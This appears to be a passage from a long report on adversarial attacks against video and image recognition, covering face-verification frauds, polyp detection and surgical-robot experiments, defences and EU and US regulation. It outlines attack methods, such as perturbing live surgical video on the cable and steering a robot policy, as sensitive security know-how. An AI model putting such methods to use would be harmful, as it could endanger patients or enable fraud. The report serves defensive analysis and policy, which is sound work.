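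Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues gave the objection its best-known slogan in the title of their 2023 paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), this collaboration between industry and university researchers could not identify an attacker who had computed gradients for a real attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) adds that security practitioners give defences against such attacks low priority for this reason. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the objection for software that detects network intrusions, but it relies on the earlier work and reports no new search for attackers.

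The alternative is cheap. The Black Hat slides list an identity photo with matching portraits at $5 on the black market, a prepared phone at $250, and software with lessons at $300. The phone in the Shanghai fraud cost 1,650 yuan (also about $250), according to ID Tech.

Some criminals used even simpler methods. According to MITRE's record of a fraud in California, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2021. He passed the checks of ID.me, an identity verification company, with forged driving licences and selfies in which he wore matching wigs. He was paid at least $3.4 million, whereas the $77 million in Shanghai was not a measure of money paid out. In December 2025, local government employees in Wenzhou used printed masks of their colleagues' faces to clock in for them, according to the OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition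 Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025).

ATLAS's own cases support the objection. MITRE classifies each case as an exercise or an incident, and 12 of the first 18 are exercises. Researchers optimised their inputs in some of these exercises. For example, MITRE's own team printed an optimised patch that made a commercial face identification service name the wrong person. But none of the six incidents involved an optimised perturbation. Two were the Shanghai and California frauds, and the other four were a flood of altered malware files, a badly configured server, a malicious software package and a campaign to teach a chatbot offensive language.

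### Are cheap attacks adversarial too?

One reply is that a simple attack is still an attack on the model. Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake, so a wig and a prepared video both qualify. On this definition, criminals clearly do attack recognition systems, and the security of those systems deserves attention.

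But this reply supports a different kind of work from adversarial training at 8/255, because making a model resist tiny changes in colour would not have stopped the wigs, the masks or the substituted video. In another case, on a construction site in Hong Kong, the model correctly matched a man's face to his own picture, but the picture was stored under six other workers' names. A foreman had arranged for someone to replace the six workers' registered face images with the man's, and the man then clocked in for all of them. ICAC's *Eight months’ jail for beating facial recognition system* describes the resulting wage fraud of more than HK$250,000.

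### Will optimised attacks become cheaper?

Another reply is that better tools will let ordinary criminals use optimised attacks. Even if real attackers don't compute gradients, they may still be able to optimise. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best one. Gilmer and colleagues found errors in a hardened digit classifier by drawing random lines across the images, and half of these attacks needed six queries or fewer.

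But the same progress also makes forged video cheaper, so the relative cost matters. An attacker who pays c per attempt and succeeds with probability p spends c/p per success on average. Suppose a forged video costs $500, an optimised attack costs $5,000, and each works half the time. The costs per success are then $1,000 and $10,000. If new tools cut the price of the optimised attack to $1,000 per attempt, it still costs $2,000 per success, so a sensible criminal would still use the forgery.

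That changes if the operator installs a detector that catches 95% of forgeries. The forged video then works only 2.5% of the time and costs $20,000 per success. An optimised attack that evades the detector for $2,000 becomes the better choice. These numbers are invented, but the situation is plausible. MITRE recommends deepfake detection for identity checks, and the detector may itself be the kind of video classifier that fails in laboratory tests. A criminal who substitutes video already controls the digital frames, so they would avoid the difficulties of a physical attack. This seems the best argument for robust models in face verification, but it rests on a prediction about what criminals will do once cheaper methods stop working.

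### Could optimised attacks go unnoticed?

A lack of reports might only mean that nobody has noticed the attacks. The fraud in California lasted 14 months even though it was crude. An optimised perturbation could be harder to spot, because a person watching the video might see nothing wrong.

The six ATLAS incidents are too few to rule this out. Even if they were a random sample of real attacks, the share of optimised attacks could be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. The phishing pages that NIST describes are better evidence. None of the 100 adversarial samples showed any optimisation, which by the same calculation puts the share at about 3% at most. But those samples came from pages the detector was uncertain about, so they could have missed good optimised attacks, which would have made the detector confidently wrong.

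Fraud also leaves evidence outside the model, because victims notice missing money and tax records become inconsistent. Investigators can then work out what the criminals did. A prolonged wave of optimised attacks on payment systems would probably have led to at least one known prosecution by now. This reasoning is less reliable for driving, because the owner of a car that brakes for no visible reason may blame an ordinary fault.

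Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper with Gilmer, disagreed with part of its argument. He thought that for security, the number of errors usually matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. He also rejected designing as if attackers were never present or always present. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a particular robust image model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A payment company could use its own fraud records to estimate how often attackers are present, which would be more useful than a general claim about what attackers do.

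### Which defence stops which attack

A signed camera signal addresses the cause of the Shanghai failure. The server sends a fresh random number r, and a protected chip in the camera uses a secret key to compute a signature from r and the video v:

s = Sign(key, v, r)

The server checks s with the matching public key. If anyone has replaced the video or changed a single pixel since the camera signed it, the check fails. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old signed recording. Any resizing or compression must happen before the camera signs the video, or an honest user's video will fail too.

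A device check, in which the phone's hardware confirms that its software is unaltered, is easier to add to existing phones. It is less certain, because an attacker may find a way to alter the software without changing the confirmation, and it may shut out honest customers with old phones. The table follows from how these defences work and doesn't come from tests:

| Attack | Signed camera signal | Device check | Model robust to small perturbations |
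|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared video replaces the camera's signal | Stops it | Usually stops it | No effect |
| Someone adds a perturbation after recording | Stops it | Usually stops it | Makes it harder |
| Mask, wig or screen in front of the camera | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| Optimised pattern in front of the camera | No effect | No effect | Helps only if training covered such patterns |
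| Someone replaces the registered face image | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Signing stops digital perturbations as well as substituted video, without reducing clean accuracy. An operator who can authenticate the signal therefore has much less reason to use adversarial training at 8/255. Authentication is easier for a school district, which buys its own cameras, than for a bank whose customers use hundreds of different phones. The altered signs and the patterned umbrella from the tests on cars and drones would still pass a signature check, because the camera recorded real objects.

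Other defences don't involve the video. Raff and colleagues reviewed supposedly real attacks, mostly from ATLAS, and one of their categories was for risks that a defender could largely reduce with existing techniques outside machine learning. The Shanghai fraud fits this category well. A tax office could limit how much a new company may invoice before an official has visited it. In the fraud that Yicai Global describes, Shanghai inspectors uncovered the false invoices by analysing tax data. The obvious remedy for the Hong Kong fraud would be to require a second person's approval before anyone can change a registered face.

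## Video analysis in endoscopy and surgery

Software that marks suspected polyps during a colonoscopy is one of the few kinds of live video recognition that doctors already use on patients. The doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for polyps, which are growths on the lining of the large intestine. Doctors usually remove adenomas, a benign type of polyp, because they can turn into cancer.

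### What the software shows the doctor

*Computer aided detection for laterally spreading tumors and sessile serrated adenomas* explains how one product, EndoScreener, works. For each frame, a neural network estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a polyp, and the software draws blue boxes around the likely areas. In tests on colonoscopy videos, it detected every polyp in at least some frames. It marked 91.64% of the frames that contained a polyp and wrongly marked 4.6% of those that didn't.

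At 25 frames per second, ten minutes of video without a polyp would contain 15,000 frames, about 690 of them with a false box. Many of these boxes probably disappear within a fraction of a second, and the doctor can dismiss the others by looking closer. A false box therefore mostly wastes the doctor's time, though it could lead to the removal of harmless tissue. A missed adenoma is usually worse, because it can keep growing until the next examination, which may be years away.

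To hide a polyp, an attacker would have to suppress the software's detection box in nearly every frame that shows the polyp. Someone using a sticker to fool a car that remembers road signs faces the same difficulty. Creating false boxes would be easier, but doctors are used to them and could switch the software off if there were too many.

### Detection with and without the software

Soleymanjahi and colleagues combined 44 randomised trials in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (2024). Doctors found at least one adenoma in 36.7% of patients without AI polyp-detection software and in 44.7% with it. In some trials, each patient had a second examination immediately after the first to reveal missed adenomas. Doctors missed 35.3% of adenomas in the first examination without the software and 16.1% with it.

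The gain is smaller for advanced neoplasia, which covers cancers and the adenomas most likely to become cancer. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that detection of these growths rose from 11.5% to 12.7% of patients. It adds that current guidance neither recommends nor advises against routine use of the software.

Results also differ between products and hospitals. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which covers 48 trials and 38,986 patients, estimates that the share of patients with a detected adenoma rises by 26% with ENDO-AID, 18% with CADEYE and 15% with GI Genius, compared with examinations without software. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* describes a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada that found almost no difference (38.4% with the software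 and 37.7% without). But with only 497 patients, that difference has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out a gain as large as the one in the 44 trials.

Even correct marks can have drawbacks. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,356 participants at hospitals where doctors already found many adenomas. Detection rose significantly only in an exploratory subgroup of people with a positive stool test. Most of the additional adenomas were tiny, and finding them led to more intensive follow-up.

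These figures give a rough limit to the harm an attacker could do by making the software miss polyps. Unlike the analysts who review gun alerts, the doctors watch the whole video, so if the software marked nothing, they would be working as they did before they had it. The combined trials suggest that in 1,000 examinations they would find an adenoma in about 80 fewer patients and advanced neoplasia in about 12 fewer.

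The harm could be greater if doctors look less carefully because they expect the software to help. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* warns that most of these systems don't show how they reach a result, which may make it hard for doctors to recognise errors or judge how much to trust the software.

An attacker might also change what the doctor sees. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh misled both a model and human experts with falsified mammograms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Diagnostic AI may be vulnerable to cyberattacks, UPMC study shows*. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* acknowledges that the researchers tested only one model. The mammograms were also still images, and a convincing forgery would be much harder in a live colonoscopy, where the doctor moves the camera and can look at the same spot from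 several angles.

### Who would profit from a wrong result

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues argue that the likely attackers are people inside medicine, who handle the images and have money at stake. Some of them repeated the argument in *Science* in 2019. One of their examples is a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If an insurer required a model to confirm each diagnosis before it paid, such a doctor could perturb the image to get the answer he wanted.

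Insurers and drug companies could have motives too. An insurer might alter mildly positive eye images so that it paid for fewer operations. A company testing a cancer drug might alter chest scans so that a model measured smaller tumours. Finlayson and colleagues cite a median revenue of up to $1.67 billion for a cancer drug four years after approval.

They also explain why a fraudster might not use a simpler method, such as submitting another patient's image. Retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could detect the substitution by comparing the new image with the patient's earlier ones. A perturbed image still matches the patient, even though the diagnosis changes. The Shanghai tax criminals did not have this reason to use a perturbation.

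Finlayson and colleagues tested such attacks on models they had trained to detect eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer. The models were 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6% accurate on unaltered images. PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.02 (about 5/255 if colour values run from 0 to 1) reduced all three accuracies to 0% when the attacker knew the model. Perturbations made on a separately trained network of the same design reduced them to 0.01%, 15.1% and 37.9%.

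All of this concerned still images, but the same motive applies to recorded video, such as heart ultrasound. A model can use a short clip to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, and doctors use this number to choose treatments. If a model's estimate from a stored clip decided whether an insurer paid or a drug trial succeeded, the people handling the file would have a reason to alter it and plenty of time to do so.

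The motive to attack the software is much weaker during a live colonoscopy. A dishonest doctor who wanted to remove harmless tissue could overrule the software without having to trick it. If an insurer started asking for the software's marks as evidence, it would be easiest to alter the recording after the examination.

Fraudsters might not alter the images, because they can get the same money without access to the video. Finlayson and colleagues describe "upcoding", in which a doctor or hospital chooses the billing codes that pay the most. Pang and Li (2025), in *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, attacked a fraud detector by making subtle changes to insurance records and claims.

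Someone who wanted to injure a patient or blackmail a hospital would have a motive to attack live video. But an attacker who could alter the video could probably also cut it off, which would be simpler. A subtle perturbation would be worth the effort only if the attacker needed the procedure to continue without anyone noticing the attack.

### From the camera to the monitor

The camera at the tip of the endoscope sends its signal to a processor. *Advancing artificial intelligence applicability in endoscopy through source-agnostic camera signal extraction* explains that the processor outputs the camera picture along with borders containing information about the patient and the examination. The detection software then analyses the picture and adds boxes to it. *A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods* says that GI Genius runs on its own hardware, which works with all brands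 of endoscope. The doctor watches the result on a monitor. In one examination described in *Artificial Intelligence and the Clinical Gaze*, the monitor stood on top of a tower of devices in front of the patient.

An attacker could try to interfere at several points along this path:

| Place | Access the attacker needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | The endoscope, before the examination | The doctor would see the pattern in every frame |
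| Cable to the detection hardware | The examination room, to install a device that alters live video | The device must work without a noticeable delay |
| Detection software | The product itself or its updates | An attacker with this access has no need for a perturbation |
| Stored recording | An account that can change files | It is too late to affect the examination |

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a doctor could stick a patterned patch on the lens of an eye camera so that another company's software labels every image as diseased. A patch on an endoscope would get in the way of the doctor's own work.

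The cable is the most plausible place for an attacker to perturb live video. The change would have to survive the software's cropping and resizing, and the position of the camera picture in the frame varies with the equipment. If the monitor and the software received separate copies of the signal, the attacker could alter only the software's copy. The doctor would then see a normal picture however large the change was, so a model that resists changes of up to 8/255 per pixel would offer little protection.

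In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021), Ono, Sugawara and colleagues built a signal generator that injected perturbations into the sensor readings for an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The perturbations changed the diagnosis in only three to five of 40 attempts, so an attack on a live medical signal can be much less reliable than one on a file.

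For stored images, Finlayson and colleagues recommend that the imaging device immediately save a hash, a short code computed from the file that will no longer match if anyone changes the file. Live video would need something like the signed camera signal proposed for face checks.

### Experiments on medical video models

No attack on a medical video device in clinical use appears to be on record, and none of the experiments described here tested an approved device. The case for treating these attacks as a priority in medicine therefore rests on laboratory results with research models and on plausible motives, though nobody has shown that those motives have led to such an attack.

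Most of the endoscopy experiments used still frames. *PolypDB* (2024) used the single-step fast gradient sign method to attack models that outline polyps. It measured the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). On white-light images, the attack lowered the overlap from 0.87 to 0.60 for PVT-CASCADE and from 0.88 to 0.58 for SSFormer-L, the two most robust models. U-Net, an older design, scored below 0.15 under every type of light. A stronger, multi-step attack would probably have lowered every model's score further.

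These results are hard to convert into a rate of missed polyps. A box drawn around an outline with an overlap of 0.58 may still be in roughly the right place, which is all the doctor needs. The software can also detect a polyp in a later frame if it misses it in one, whereas the experiment scored each picture separately.

*Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) applied the same method and PGD to still images from endoscopy and heart ultrasound, and the models' scores fell as the perturbation budget grew. Studies of other organs suggest that ultrasound needs attacks designed for it. *Adversarial attacks on deep learning models for fatty liver disease classification* (2020) changed how the machine reconstructs a picture from the ultrasound signal and fooled a liver model in 13 of 27 cases. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based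 Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) developed two attacks that work without access to the model's parameters.

Some attacks on medical images use perturbations that may be too small for a real video signal to carry. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) reports that one attack on a chest X-ray model succeeded more than 98% of the time while changing each pixel by at most 0.3/255. Ordinary video stores colours in whole steps of 1/255, so rounding would remove such a change, and the attack would work only on the numbers inside the computer.

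*Why Deep Surgical Models Fail?* (Cheng et al., 2023) describes attacks on models that name the instrument, action and tissue in each surgical image. It concludes that making such models more reliable depends on which image features they use, some of which have no real connection with the action. *GUARDIAN* (Khan, Nawaz et al., 2025) also studies attacks on surgical action recognition and proposes a defence.

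### A surgical robot that follows the video

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network that uses video to control a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot while a surgeon only supervises. This is more dangerous than a system that only labels surgical actions, because the network's errors can move an instrument. No hospital uses such a system on patients yet; surgeons control the da Vinci robots in clinical use.

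Write a for the movement the network would choose from the real picture and a′ for the one it chooses from the altered picture. A disruptive attack makes the two as different as possible:

maximise ‖a′ − a‖²

A steering attack adds an offset b, the direction in which the attacker wants the robot to move, and brings the movement as close as possible to that target:

minimise ‖a′ − (a + b)‖²

In one task, the robot had to pick up a piece of foam from a soft artificial wound and put it in a container. The table gives the share of runs in which it succeeded under disruptive attacks on three networks, with ten runs for each combination:

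| Change to the video | ACT | Diffusion Policy | π₀ | Time to alter one picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 70% | – |
| Random noise | 90% | 80% | 60% | 0.1 ms |
| One fixed perturbation, prepared in advance | 60% | 50% | 0% | 0.1 ms |
| PGD, repeated for each picture | 0% | 0% | 0% | 84–4,642 ms |
| A small network trained to produce perturbations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4–8 ms |

Over 620 runs, which also included a suturing task, the attacks reduced success rates by an average of 61%. Each percentage comes from a small sample, so even ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%. But random noise did little harm, so the perturbations clearly caused most of the failures.

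The attacker has to keep up with the operation's video, which at 25 frames per second shows a new picture every 40 milliseconds. PGD needed more than three seconds per picture for two of the networks, a delay that a surgeon would almost certainly notice. The trained network was fast enough, but its changes were easier to see. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, its pictures scored 0.68 to 0.81, compared with 0.96 or 0.97 for PGD. Jin and colleagues designed the network's changes to look like a change in lighting, so a surgeon might notice them without suspecting an attack.

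The attacks were less precise at steering the robot than at disrupting it. In the foam task, the best steering attack moved the chosen joint in the intended direction by at most 4.6% of its normal movement on average, and PGD pushed two of the three networks slightly the wrong way. The robot still failed nearly every run under these two attacks. A small average can also include a single sudden movement, which might be enough to tear tissue.

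The attacker in these experiments knew the neural network's parameters and could alter the video on its way to the robot. Such access to the video is becoming more realistic as remote surgery moves from private lines to commercial 5G and fibre networks. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers intercepted a surgeon's commands because the connection did not check who was sending them. An attacker who could change the commands would have no reason to alter the video, so securing the connection in both directions should come before making the neural network robust.

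The laboratory setup also differed from an operation in that the camera was mounted outside the body and the robot worked on artificial tissue. Even without an attack, the networks failed the foam task in 10% to 30% of runs, far too often for use on a patient.

### Smoke, blood and unfamiliar equipment

Surgical video is difficult to analyse even without an attack. *DACAT* (2024) lists camera movement, blood and smoke among the causes of errors in recognising the stages of an operation, and *AVPDN* (2025) names constant camera movement as a problem for polyp detection.

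Differences in equipment and patients between hospitals can reduce a model's accuracy more than smoke does. *Towards Robust Algorithms for Surgical Phase Recognition via Digital Twin Representation* (2024) tested a standard model for recognising the stages of an operation. It was 76.4% accurate on heavily degraded videos from a familiar collection, 51.1% on a different collection and only 8.9% on robotic operations from the researchers' own institution. A model that first converts the video into a simplified description of the scene reached 80.3%, 67.9% and 99.8% on the same three sets. The extreme gap on the last set may partly reflect something unusual about those videos, but the standard model failed there as badly as models do under many white-box attacks.

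*PolypDB* allows a rough comparison of an attack with an ordinary change of imaging setting on the same task. Without any attack, PVT-CASCADE and SSFormer-L both scored about 0.67 on pictures taken with blue light imaging, a setting on some endoscopes. This is about 0.2 below their white-light scores, while the attack lowered their scores by 0.27 and 0.30. The blue-light pictures may also have been harder for other reasons. Under another setting, linked colour imaging, the two models' scores fell by less than 0.04.

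Smaller differences between patients also matter. In *Polyp-E* (2024), editing the size of polyps in images lowered the models' scores for outlining them by 9% to 11% on average. According to the liver study, changing a scanner's settings could accidentally cause the same kind of error as the study's attack.

*SegSTRONG-C* (2024) offers a good way to measure such effects. A robot repeats exactly the same movements with smoke, blood, different lighting or a different background, so any change in the model's accuracy must come from the disturbance. A similar check would be useful for heart ultrasound. Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026) write in *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI* that automated analysis there still lacks effective safeguards. Using 4,010 videos, they tested whether a model's internal representations could identify the recordings it was likely to misread. If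 so, a hospital could send those recordings to a specialist, whatever had caused the problem.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Finlayson and colleagues recognise this as an ethical conflict in medicine, where it can lead to wrong diagnoses for other patients. In colonoscopy, the software increases the detection of advanced neoplasia by only 1.2 percentage points. A more robust model that missed a few more growths could lose much of that benefit in every examination, while protecting against an attack that nobody has reported.

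Attack methods can still improve ordinary performance. *Detector-guided Adversarial Diffusion Attacker* (2025) uses a polyp detector's gradients to generate images of harmless areas that the detector mistakes for polyps, then adds them to the training data to reduce the false detections that doctors already see.

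## What the law requires of developers and operators

The law may require manufacturers of medical video devices to prepare for attacks, even though nobody has reported one on such a device. The European Union's AI Act expressly covers inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake, but only for some systems and not before December 2027. Laws on vehicles and medical devices already apply, but they mostly address software and network security.

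### Article 15 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), has special requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples, which the article defines as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

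This definition doesn't limit how much an attacker may change the input or require the change to be invisible. A prepared video of a face or a poster that looks like a road sign could therefore qualify, as both would under Gilmer and colleagues' broad definition. It is less clear whether the article covers authorised users, such as a doctor who alters a patient's recording to get a payment approved. Finlayson and colleagues consider people like this doctor the most likely attackers in medicine.

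Article 15 doesn't set a minimum level of robustness. Developers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but they probably don't have to state its accuracy under attack. A developer could therefore advertise high accuracy on clean inputs without mentioning how badly the system does when attacked.

The article also covers ordinary failures. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those from their surroundings, and developers may use backups to achieve this. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) finds shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect their legal terms with those of machine learning research. The article does not give attacks priority over ordinary failures, and its wording on ordinary failures is, if anything, stricter.

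These duties fall on the developer. An operator must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. If the system identifies people remotely by their faces, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the Act allows exceptions for the police and border authorities.

### Which systems it covers, and from when

The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a product that EU safety law regulates, or part of one, if that product needs an outside safety assessment. It can also be high-risk if Annex III of the AI Act lists its purpose.

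In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, postponed the requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Applied to video recognition, the rules give roughly this result:

| System | High-risk? | Article 15 applies from |
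|---|---|---|
| Software that identifies a burglary suspect's face in camera footage | Yes (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Police body camera that infers aggression from posture and face | Yes (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Polyp detection software | Normally yes (medical device) | 2 August 2028 |
| Software that steers a car or drone | Possibly | No date; vehicle or aviation law applies instead |
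| Face check when a customer logs in to a bank | No | – |
| Software that follows a suspect by clothing and body outline | No | – |

Most of the surveillance examples come from the European Commission, and they show that a system's legal status depends on its purpose, not on how easily someone could fool it. A camera that recognises a fight from people's movements alone may not be on the list, while one that infers anger from their faces and posture is, even if both use the same neural network.

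Annex III, as reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as face verification. The face check in the Shanghai tax fraud would therefore not have been high-risk on this ground, even though criminals have attacked such systems. Other laws, such as those on payments, may still require a bank to secure its checks.

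The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of the Act's list of product laws, where sector rules replace Article 15, but left medical devices in Section A, where Article 15 applies directly. However, by August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit requirements that medical device law or another Section A law already covers equally well. A separate bill, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would move medical devices to Section B too.

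A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exemption could discourage a manufacturer from hardening an older system against attacks, because extensive retraining might count as a significant change and make all the requirements apply.

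### Missing standards and borrowed models

Technical standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into tests that a developer can run. A developer that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. But the standards are late, which is one reason the European Union gave for the postponement. The law firm White & Case's July 2026 summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, notes that many were still in development.

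The delay also means that the developer of a remote face identification system needs an outside body to assess it. With a suitable standard, the developer could do the assessment itself. A standard might also specify which attacks to test against. For a mixture of experts, it would need to include separate attacks on the router and the experts.

A high-risk system in a connected product, such as a network camera, will also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it could leave adversarial examples poorly tested if assessors concentrate on passwords, updates and network connections. The requirements on accuracy and ordinary errors will still apply.

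Under the Omnibus, if a company turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, the original supplier must also tell it about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. The supplier can avoid this duty by clearly ruling out high-risk uses. Where the duty applies, the company could find out whether a video model contains a router and test that router before selling a product.

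### Cybersecurity rules for vehicles

The AI Act leaves cars mainly to vehicle law. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The European Union expects sector laws to include requirements like those of Article 15 "in due course", but it set no deadline. Civil drones are in a similar position under aviation law.

For now, the main rule on attacks is UN Regulation 155, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. To get a vehicle approved, a manufacturer needs a cybersecurity management system, a set of procedures for finding and assessing threats, testing countermeasures and monitoring vehicles after sale. The certificate for this system lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must also exhaustively assess the risks to each type of vehicle, deal with those it finds and report to the approval authority at least once a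 year.

The United States doesn't apply Regulation 155. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, whatever the cause. For example, it investigated unexpected braking by Teslas that were already on the road.

A UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) and a global technical regulation, which countries have to adopt into their own law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, document an argument that it is safe, and monitor it after it goes into use.

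The UN rules on automated driving cover systems that do all the driving, so they don't apply to the sign displays and driver-assistance systems that researchers attacked with stickers and projectors. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a comment from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning, not the definitive validation of the technology.

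### Is a misleading sign a cyberattack?

It is unclear whether Regulation 155 covers a misleading poster beside the road. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles and their functions from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. The poster doesn't touch any component, and the camera works as intended, giving the software an accurate picture of a misleading object. On this reading, the poster is a road safety problem rather than a cybersecurity one, like a real sign that someone has turned the wrong way.

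The regulation's list of threats also includes some that don't involve hacking, such as using a magnet to falsify the reading of a gearbox sensor. By the same reasoning, a pattern designed to make a sign reader report a false speed limit might also count. However, the magnet falsifies the measurement itself, whereas with the pattern the software misinterprets a correct measurement.

The answer may therefore depend on the method of attack. Injecting false signals into a car's camera, as in the simulated attacks of *AD²*, fits the definition well. Displaying a stop sign on a hacked billboard involves a cyberattack on the billboard, not the car. Printed posters and stickers are the hardest to fit into the definition. A careful manufacturer would include them in its risk assessment anyway, since researchers have shown that posters can work on commercial cars.

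For a fully automated car, it should matter less whether a misleading sign counts as an attack. The manufacturer has to show that its driving system is acceptably safe on real roads, where it will encounter damaged, misplaced and fake signs. The 2026 rules seem to cover such signs through this general duty. An approval authority could ask how the car responds to a 5 km/h sign on a motorway without having to prove that someone put it there on purpose.

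### Medical devices in the United States

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since March 2023, applies to "cyber devices", which are medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. A manufacturer that applies for authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must submit a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. It must also supply updates and have processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure.

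Polyp detection hardware that can connect to a hospital network would probably qualify. The law would then clearly cover someone who breaks into the device and alters its video. It is less certain whether the law would cover a patterned patch on the lens, for the same reason as with a poster in front of a car. Either way, a manufacturer could satisfy the section without reporting how often its model resists a perturbation.

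The FDA revised its cybersecurity guidance in 2025 to explain section 524B. The guidance recommends that manufacturers model possible threats, assess the risks and submit the results of security tests, including attempts to break into the device. These tests could cover the AI model as well as the video connection, which the attacker used in the telesurgery experiments.

A second piece of FDA guidance, a draft from January 2025, covers the design, development, deployment and maintenance of AI-enabled devices, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The draft lists model evasion, another term for the use of adversarial examples, among the threats to consider. The FDA later placed the final version on the lower-priority part of its list of planned guidance.

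The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how a manufacturer can describe the changes it plans to make to a model and how it will assess them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. A plan might include retraining the model against newly discovered attacks and checking that the new version still finds as many polyps on unaltered video.

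None of this guidance is binding. Knobbe Martens, another law firm, quotes the FDA as saying that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Manufacturers usually have good reason to follow it because the FDA also decides on their applications, but they may show that a device is safe in another way.

### Few rules for school gun detection

No US federal law appears to set a minimum accuracy or robustness for gun detection software in schools, or to require approval before a company sells it. General law still applies, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against false advertising. In November 2024 it accused Evolv, which makes walk-through scanners, of misleading customers about how well its product detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and allowed some schools to cancel their contracts.

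Courts can also hold a supplier or school district liable for harm, as the students in Baltimore County are asking. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a rule against false claims doesn't help if the supplier never made a claim about attacks. School districts could partly fill this gap by requiring testing, reporting and a reliable cancellation procedure in their contracts.

A European school might not be much better protected. A gun detector that doesn't identify anyone falls outside the AI Act's biometric categories, but Annex III also lists systems intended for dispatching emergency services, including the police. Software that alerts the police directly could fall under that entry, while software that alerts only the school's staff probably would not.

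### A number or a process

None of these rules appears to require a video model to reach a particular robust accuracy:

| Rule | Binding? | Minimum robustness score | Documented process |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 and related articles | Yes, from 2027 or 2028 | No | Yes |
| UN Regulation 155 | Yes, in countries that apply it | No | Yes |
| 2026 rules on automated driving | Yes, in countries that apply them | Apparently none | Yes |
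| Section 524B | Yes | No | Yes |
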